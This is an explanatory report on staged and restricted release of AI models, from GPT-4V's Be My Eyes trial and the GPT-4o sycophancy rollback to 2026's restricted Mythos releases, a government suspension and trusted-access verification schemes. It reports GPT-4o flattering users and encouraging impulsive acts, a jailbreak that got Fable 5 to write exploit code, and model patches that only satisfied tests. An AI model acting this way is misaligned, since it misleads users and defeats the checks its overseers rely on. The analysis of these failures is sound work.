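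OpenAI held back one feature, image input, and released it in stages. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes a trial with Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for visually impaired people. The trial began in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers, and by September it had 16,000, requesting about 25,000 image descriptions a day. More than a thousand other testers tried the feature over three months. OpenAI analysed a sample of their traffic to see how often people asked the model to identify someone, give medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs.

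OpenAI changed the product in response. Blind testers wanted to know what people in photos looked like, so the company began designing a way to describe faces without naming anyone. Testers also found that the model made things up, such as a menu item that did not exist, but they reported fewer errors as the trial went on. For other sensitive questions about people in images, OpenAI had the model refuse broadly at first and hoped to allow low-risk questions later.

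### Who decides, and how a company pulls back

In each of these cases, OpenAI itself decided when to move to the next stage. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Testers chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, and a board could also pick testers with a wider range of uses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would go further and have regulators run the tiers of access. A board would have to act quickly to be of much use, because a company loses sales while it waits for approval and cannot delay when it needs to withdraw a model.

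Pulling back need not mean switching the model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list five kinds of response:

- blocking particular users or groups
- limiting how often people can use the model
- filtering its answers or removing a feature
- prohibiting certain uses
- shutting the model down

In one of their scenarios, a company raises its limit on requests per hour, which makes it practical for users to build autonomous agents. Some use these agents for cyberattacks and political destabilisation, so the company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services. The model has not changed since its pre-release tests, but users have found new uses for it, so the company needs to be able to restrict access even after the last stage of release.

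O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance what would trigger a restriction and who has the authority to order it. They also recommend writing the right to restrict access into customer contracts and planning fallbacks for businesses that depend on the model. Without this preparation, staff would have to argue about lost revenue, legal risk and angry customers during an incident.

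### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, went through several of these steps, but the updated model was still sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

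OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the launch. The new version had done well in automated tests. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not flag sycophancy as such, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company decided to launch because of the good test results, despite the testers' vague concerns.

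The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training, which it thinks probably contributed to the problem, and the test counted the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on the test, however many people took part.

OpenAI released the update over two days, Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, which left little time to notice problems before everyone had it. OpenAI then monitored the update for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

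The early stage failed, but the rollback worked within about five days of the first release. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to add an optional "alpha" stage for some updates, in which volunteers give direct feedback. The second promise addresses the mistake most directly, since OpenAI had overruled a warning.

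### Safety, servers or publicity?

Companies also release products gradually because they are short of servers or want to build anticipation. From outside, a waiting list looks the same in all three cases, and the motives can overlap, as they did with GPT-3. Better evidence comes from how the company runs the stages:

| Evidence | If the reason is safety | If it is server capacity | If it is marketing |
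|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for widening access | A safeguard works, or misuse stays below a set level | More computing power becomes available | A launch date arrives |
| First users | People likely to find faults or unlikely to cause harm | As many as the servers can handle | Press and prized customers |
| Main measurements | Misuse and failed safeguards | Speed and outages | Sign-ups and publicity |
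| Response to a safety problem | Wait or pull back | Continue if the servers cope | Continue unless it hurts the brand |

The most convincing evidence that a company stages its releases for safety would be if it extended a stage because of a safety finding, despite having spare capacity and eager customers. It would also help if the company published its condition for widening access before the stage began, because outsiders could then check whether the company followed it.

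By this standard, the evidence that OpenAI staged GPT-3 for safety is mixed. OpenAI reviewed applications and used what it learned to change its safeguards, but it also said the models were expensive to run, and its announcement set no measurable condition for ending the waiting list. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4's image input, where OpenAI looked for specific risks in the traffic and changed the product before the wide release. A gradual rollout with no sign of such checks should not count as staged release in operation.

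### Can a small stage catch a rare harm?

The sycophancy in GPT-4o was common enough for OpenAI to notice within days. But the main objection to staged release is that a small group of users will probably never run into very rare harms.

Suppose that a model causes a certain harm once in every 100,000 uses, and that each use carries the same independent risk. The chance of seeing the harm at least once in 10,000 uses is:

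1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

A company would therefore miss it about nine times in ten. Larger stages do much better:

| Uses in the stage | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The 16,000 testers at Be My Eyes made 25,000 requests a day, a rate that would have reached 300,000 uses in 12 days. The original 200 testers would have needed more than two and a half years at the same rate per person.

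Even these figures are optimistic, because they apply only if the company notices every case. If it notices half, the chance of catching the harm in 10,000 uses falls to about 5%. Trusted testers are also unlikely to behave like criminals, so a stage restricted to them may reveal little about deliberate misuse, however long it lasts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial remedy. Some requests are much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer, so they replace the single risk above with a separate probability, p_i, for each request. The chance of at least one harmful answer in n requests is then:

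1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

The researchers estimated how likely each request was to produce the harmful answer, even when the model usually refused, because a test that records one harmless answer per request gives little information about that probability. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest requests in a small test to the riskiest request in a much larger set.

The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A company can use forecasts this accurate to recognize that a clean test result is misleading, but not to prove that a model is safe. The method also assumes that later requests resemble those in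 the test, which will not hold when attackers adapt to a model's refusals.

Defenders of staged release can reply that the company does not have to catch every problem in the first stage, because it can still reverse a later stage. This reply is strongest when the release has several stages of increasing size. With stages of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 uses, the harm in the example would almost certainly appear before the end of the third stage, with about 11 cases expected across all three. If the company went straight from the first stage to a billion uses a day, it could expect 10,000 cases on the first day at that scale.

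Staged release works only if the company detects the harm, still controls the model, and is willing to withdraw it even though customers rely on it. A company that has published the weights no longer has that control. Some harms are also too severe for a company to wait for the first case and learn from it. If a single answer could help someone build a biological weapon, withdrawing the model afterwards would be too late, so the company would have to rely on its tests before release, its safeguards and its choice of who gets access.

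## What did the restricted releases of 2026 show?

Staged release ranked in the lower half of the practices in the 2023 survey, but it became front-page news in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally good tools. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this restricted release a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models. Within three months OpenAI had restricted two releases of its own, and a US government order had led Anthropic to switch off two models.

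### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because, according to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, mostly without human guidance. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

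This capability is dual-use, because the same search can help someone fix a flaw or exploit it. Releasing the model to everyone on the first day would have let attackers and defenders start at the same time, and Anthropic wanted defenders to start first. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

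Anthropic also said that before it could offer models of this class widely, it needed safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to stage the safeguards as well as the model, by trying new ones first on an upcoming, less dangerous model in its Opus line.

### From fifty partners to the public

Anthropic soon wanted more partners. On 30 April, Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026) quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House opposed adding roughly 70 organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. It objected over computing power as well as security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion on 2 June, when its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations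 in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with partners and the US government. Many of the new organisations supplied power, water, healthcare or communications.

Anthropic said in the same announcement that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 to the public one week later, on 9 June.

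Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explained. In Fable 5, safeguards redirect certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers) to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners received it.

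Anthropic's two June announcements are less contradictory than they look. On 2 June it said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. With Fable 5 it gave up much of the precision by deliberately setting its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. But none of its announcements that spring set a measurable condition, such as a maximum rate at which testers could get past the safeguards, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had met its condition or relaxed it.

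| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview announced | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing expanded | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 released | The public (Fable 5); selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Both suspended | Nobody |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 partly cleared | A set of US organisations |
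| 1 July | Fable 5 restored | The public |
| By 6 October | Mythos 5.1 released | Vetted organisations |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 released | The public (Fable 5.2); vetted security teams and life scientists (Mythos 5.2) |

### The June suspension

The US government intervened three days after Fable 5's public release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that an export control directive received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls based on users'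 nationality.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, a Project Glasswing partner, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Weaker models that Anthropic tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic objected that recalling commercial models over such narrow bypasses would halt new releases across the industry if it became the general standard.

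Nearly all of this detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in downplaying the finding. Its comparison with weaker models is still the right test, because a jailbreak matters only if it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Other researchers who have the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 100 organisations regained access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, but foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated with the government about them.

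As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first of these.

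The withdrawal took only hours, even after a public launch, but the defenders using Mythos 5 lost access along with everyone else.

### OpenAI's releases and the government's list

OpenAI followed Anthropic's example in the spring with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would go first to trusted "cyber defenders", not the general public, Hart (2026) reported. The model was OpenAI's most permissive cyber tier, but its safeguards still blocked help with stealing credentials, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems, according to Claw Times (2026).

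OpenAI's next restricted release was partly the government's idea. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to a small set of approved partners at first. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day. Breached.Company (2026) counted roughly 20 participating organisations.

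OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also gave a safety reason for the preview. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had not crossed the Critical threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but OpenAI thought that tests could not capture every way people might use it. It planned to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards stopped misuse without hindering normal work. These are good reasons to stage a release, but OpenAI expected a general release "in the coming weeks" and named no result that would delay it. It also said that government approval of this kind should not become the long-term default.

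Accounts differ on how much control the government had over which customers got access. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were participating. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) described case-by-case approval on criteria that remained unclear.

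In July the dispute widened to Anthropic's partners. CNBC, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the administration was using a new cybersecurity programme called Gold Eagle to decide who got access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) described this as already happening, but noted that the White House called participation voluntary. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful* said only that future releases "could require" approval. Benzinga's more cautious wording is safer to rely on, since both articles depend on CNBC's anonymous sources. Companies still had reason to take the government's wishes seriously, even without a formal veto, because it had switched off two models in June.

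Google took part in these events mainly as a customer. It was a launch partner of Project Glasswing and helped draft the jailbreak scale.

### Restricting permission instead of the model

By autumn Anthropic was regularly releasing one model in two versions, a Fable for everyone and a Mythos for vetted users. On 6 October it moved the members of Project Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, a trusted-access programme with three tiers to which security teams can apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output, down from $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview once the free credits ran out. Access had also become easier to apply for, although users must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

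Anthropic's own test results show why restricting a single model was no longer enough. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Mythos 5.1, which was reserved for vetted organisations, scored 78.3%, while Opus 5.5, which anyone could buy with its safeguards on, scored 81.3% with them off. By then, Anthropic was restricting the public's use of an ability that several of its models had. This arrangement works only as well as the classifiers that enforce it and the checks that decide who is exempt.

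### Did defenders get ahead?

Anthropic publishes data on part of the benefit. It uses Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to scan open-source software and privately reports flaws to the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after each project. The table compares counts from Anthropic's dashboard on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026) with earlier counts, most of which Openwall (2026) quoted from the same dashboard in May.

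| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled in just over five months, but the number without a patch grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

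A critical review in November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, reported far fewer fixes. It counted entries in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, broke down the ledger's 7,349 entries: 217 fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

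*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, compares the review with the dashboard and points out that maintainers had released fixes for 629 findings, but the ledger listed only 217 as "fixed". Roughly 400 of the 4,866 therefore probably had a fix already. The 629 is the better measure of repair because it includes patches from maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. It also weakens VulnCheck's harshest comparison, that Anthropic had recorded just 15 more fixes since September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noted in September that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, so by that measure maintainers had fixed about 200 more by November.

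Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. That definition doesn't support Garrity's further reading of the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The duplicates do give a reason to distrust the headline figure of 37,966, which counts suspected flaws before anyone has reviewed them.

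The evidence better supports Garrity's doubts about quality. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of the reports they received. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Among the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic reported that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had examined. It also counts bugs that the maintainers already knew about or would not fix.

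Reviewing flaws now takes longer than finding them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) named human review as the bottleneck. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. That moves the work to people who were already overloaded, some of whom had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down its reports.

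AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably enough to solve the problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, in versions with safeguards relaxed for security professionals, repair six serious and complex flaws. Both models rarely repaired a flaw completely. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Neither model was of the Mythos class, so newer ones may do better.

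A head start protects people only if the fix reaches their computers before attackers can find the same flaw. Between 22 May and 2 November, a period of 164 days, the number of patched flaws rose by 532, or about 3.2 a day. At that pace, the outstanding reports would take almost four years to clear:

(5,087 − 629) / (532 / 164) ≈ 1,374 days

Even if half of them were false alarms, the rest would take nearly two years. Anthropic's lead was much shorter. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By 26 June, 80 days after Project Glasswing began, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. Even after a patch is released, attackers can use the disclosed flaw against anyone who has not installed it. Axios reported that Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for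 an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

The head start looks more valuable for organisations that fix their own code, which the dashboard leaves out. Anthropic reported in its May *Project Glasswing* update (2026) that its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks had included over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release. Anthropic selected these examples, and it gave no total for how many of the flaws its partners had fixed. But the examples suggest that a few weeks' lead can greatly help a company with engineers ready to act.

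A weaker model that more people could use may have done as much good as a restricted one. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sells, had patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The comparison is rough because the flaws are not equally serious, but it suggests that who fixes the flaws matters at least as much as which model finds them.

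None of these figures measures how well the restriction served its other purpose, keeping the model from attackers. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the danger was overstated. This is weak evidence, because attackers have less chance to exploit a flaw that defenders hear about first. Nobody can count the attacks that would have followed a public release in April.

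### Who chose the partners, and who checked?

The eleven launch partners were ten large US companies and the Linux Foundation, which is also based in the United States. SecurityPal (2026) argued that the benefits also went to large companies, which patched faster, while open-source projects had fixed only 75 of the serious flaws reported to them by late May. Anthropic's best reply is that these companies' software runs nearly everywhere, so fixing it also protects people without access to Mythos. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people.

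That is a good reason to start with large suppliers, but it doesn't remove their competitive advantage. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model and the best at writing software that Anthropic had tested, so even partners who used it only for security gained early experience that their rivals could not get. The bias towards US organisations grew in June, when the government decided who got Mythos 5 back first. A foreign hospital or power company had little reason to think it was less exposed to attack than an American one.

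Some critics suspected a publicity campaign. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Garrity wondered at first whether Project Glasswing was mostly marketing. But independent evidence showed that the ability was real. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction was justified (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic may have exaggerated the number and severity of the flaws and still been right to hold the model back.

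The lack of outside control is the more serious problem. Anthropic chose the partners and judged for itself when its safeguards were ready. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work, but in October it moved its partners into a programme of its own. British and American government testers examined Fable 5's safeguards, but the public learned from Anthropic that the American testers had judged them extraordinarily strong.

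The ledger is a partial exception. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint computed from the details of the flaw, before it reveals those details. Anyone can later check that the two match, so Anthropic can't change a finding without being detected. A hash doesn't show that a flaw is serious or even real. But VulnCheck could write its review only because Anthropic had published a list of findings to count. OpenAI published no similar record of what its partners achieved in the GPT-5.6 preview.

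Officials do not profit from a launch, so government control could in principle supply the missing check, but in 2026 it mostly shifted decisions made in private from companies to officials. The June directive came without a published standard, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that US approval of frontier models lacked a set process. Anthropic said that it accepted the government's right to block unsafe releases, provided that the law set out a transparent and fair procedure. OpenAI also asked for a repeatable procedure. Predictable rules would benefit both companies, as well as a hospital that wanted to know why it had been left off the list.

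## How are customers checked before they get access?

A hospital that was not included in the first restricted releases of 2026 can now apply for a Mythos model. Anthropic and OpenAI decide such applications by running a know-your-customer (KYC) check and asking what work the applicant wants to do. Checking identity is the easier part, because banks have done it for decades.

### What an identity check can establish

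US banks check their customers partly because laws such as the Bank Secrecy Act and the PATRIOT Act can penalise a bank that ignores signs of money laundering. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a security practitioner's blog post, describes three parts of the banks' method. A bank confirms that a real person or company is behind each account, works out what normal activity for that customer would look like so it can spot unusual activity, and examines high-risk customers more closely.

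Like banks, AI developers check customers' identities and look more closely at risky customers. It is harder for them to copy how banks recognize normal activity, because a bank can compare a transfer with the customer's income and past payments, while a developer has to interpret what people write.

| Question | Usual evidence | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant a real person? | Government ID, compared with a live selfie | Whether the same person will use the account |
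| Does the company exist, and can the applicant act for it? | Registration number, tax records, official documents | What its employees will do |
| Who owns the company? | Ownership records | Whether someone else controls it informally |
| Is anyone involved under sanctions? | Government sanctions lists | Whether an unlisted person is acting for a listed one |
| Does the applicant mean harm? | None that settles it | Nearly everything |

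OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* mentions checks against business and tax records, followed by "compliance or risk screening", which could include the questions about ownership and sanctions that banks routinely ask.

A customer's documents don't show what they intend to do, and often their request doesn't either. In *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, the security writer jakubfras gives the example that an application's owner and an attacker would use the same words to ask a model to find its vulnerabilities. Identity checks help only indirectly. People who have given their real name may behave better because they are easier to trace, and a company can recognise someone it has banned if they use the same passport again.

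Developers therefore look for signs of past good conduct, such as published research or professional certificates, but honest people can lack these too. When harmful applicants are rare, even a good check will refuse mostly honest people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 people apply and 100 of them mean harm. A check that stops 90% of the harmful applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others would refuse 90 harmful people and 4,995 honest ones, so about 98% of those refused would be honest. Ten harmful applicants would still get in.

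### One application, from refusal to approval

In spring 2026, the researcher behind a software security newsletter asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help analyse a worm. The worm had spread through a hijacked password tool and searched victims' computers for logins to AI coding assistants, including Claude Code. Claude Code refused and gave a link to the Cyber Verification Program (AppSec Santa, 2026), which Anthropic had opened in April alongside Claude Opus 4.7.

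On a short form, the researcher chose a way of accessing Claude, described the defensive work and promised to avoid a list of prohibited uses. As evidence, the researcher named the one-person newsletter and cited its article on the worm and analyses by three security companies. Anthropic had promised a decision within two business days. The researcher applied at noon, received approval at 3:27 pm, then sent the same question again and got a full technical answer.

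AppSec Santa took this as a sign that the system worked, and for this applicant it did. But anyone can cite a public article, and the account doesn't explain how Anthropic confirmed that the applicant really ran the newsletter. It also doesn't mention a passport or selfie.

Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a letter sent to a different applicant on 2 September, shows what approval meant in practice. Anthropic would stop blocking dual-use work such as basic penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with the owner's permission, but only on one account and for the uses described in the application. It would keep monitoring the account and could narrow or revoke the approval. It would still block ransomware development, mass data theft and the servers that criminals use to control hacked machines. Anthropic also warned that its safeguards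 might still interrupt legitimate work, and offered a form for reporting such mistakes.

The process has become much more demanding since 6 October. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a security firm that wants to test its own systems with fewer restrictions goes through these steps:

1. An administrator signs in to a verification portal and applies as a business. Individuals can apply too, but only for the lowest tier.
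2. The administrator shows a physical government ID, may have to take a live selfie, and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number.
3. The firm describes its work and confirms that it has certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication.
4. For the middle tier, it adds evidence of its competence. An established firm can use an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller one needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent sample of its work.
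5. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the middle one, though high demand has made the middle tier slower.
6. After approval, the administrator switches on the access for chosen staff.

A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A criminal could still set up a plausible firm, but would need either a year and some qualified accomplices or skill at forgery.

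Anthropic enforces some of the security controls through its software. If a firm gives middle-tier access to more than 75 people, for instance, every workspace loses access until the number falls. For other controls, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic relies on the firm's word.

### The schemes in December 2026

The table compares the main schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies reserve the right to ask applicants for more.

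| Scheme | Who can apply | What the company checks | Who decides | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Organisations that use the API | A representative's ID, business records, or both | OpenAI | Some models and features |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and intended use; for individuals, also a hardware key | OpenAI | Fewer refusals of defensive security work on some models |
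| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Security expertise, intended use and trustworthiness | OpenAI | Fewer refusals on the strongest models, and a specialised cyber model |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose and controls on staff | OpenAI | General models for biological research |
| Anthropic identity verification | Claude users whom Anthropic prompts | ID and sometimes a selfie | Anthropic, through the company Persona | Certain capabilities, or continued use |
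| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, security work and account security | Anthropic | Malware analysis and confirmation of flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | As above, plus proof of offensive testing work | Anthropic | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | As above, plus authority to test critical systems | Anthropic, with the US government | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
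| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists | Professional research need | Anthropic, with the US government in its development and first enrolments | Mythos models for biological research and development |

OpenAI's organisation verification is the oldest of these. When it began in April 2025, a representative had to show a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check applied to upcoming models but not existing ones, and OpenAI accepted IDs from about 200 countries, according to heise online's *AI access only with verification*. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a "small minority of developers" deliberately broke its rules. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner called the measure a "baby step" because it does nothing about what people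 do once they have access.

OpenAI originally allowed one person to verify about four organisations a year. It now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and warns that it may block access after repeated attempts. It accepts passports, driving licences, residence permits and several other physical documents, but not scans or digital IDs.

OpenAI added Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 for people whose legitimate security work its models had refused to help with. The scheme's premise, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), was that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates its Blue and Red tiers to 10 August.

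Individuals in the scheme also need a hardware security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps to sign in. It stores a secret that never leaves the device, so a thief who has only the password can't get in, and the owner can't copy the login for someone else. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. OpenAI first said the rule would start on 1 September (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*), but later gave existing members until 1 October. Anyone who turns the protection off loses access and must then verify their identity again.

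The key makes an account harder to steal or share, which an ID check at sign-up cannot do. A verified user could still hand the key to a stranger, but this would be impractical for a business that resells access to hundreds of people.

An independent researcher who passes every check may get more from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Individuals with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for security work, though not to write exploits. OpenAI offers individuals only Daybreak Blue, and it keeps its ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for Blue users. Even organisations in the Red tier need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

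Anthropic started using Persona, an identity-checking company, in April 2026. By June the checks were about to reach some ordinary consumers, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes prompts that appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine "platform integrity checks". So users can't always know beforehand whether Anthropic will ask for a passport.

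In biology, Anthropic was already vetting some users by hand in 2025, before the 2026 programmes began. It exempted them from some of its classifiers after checking that their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and handled information securely. Researchers can now apply for such access through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the company enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government before opening the programme more widely. Participants can use Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, while all its other safeguards stay in place.

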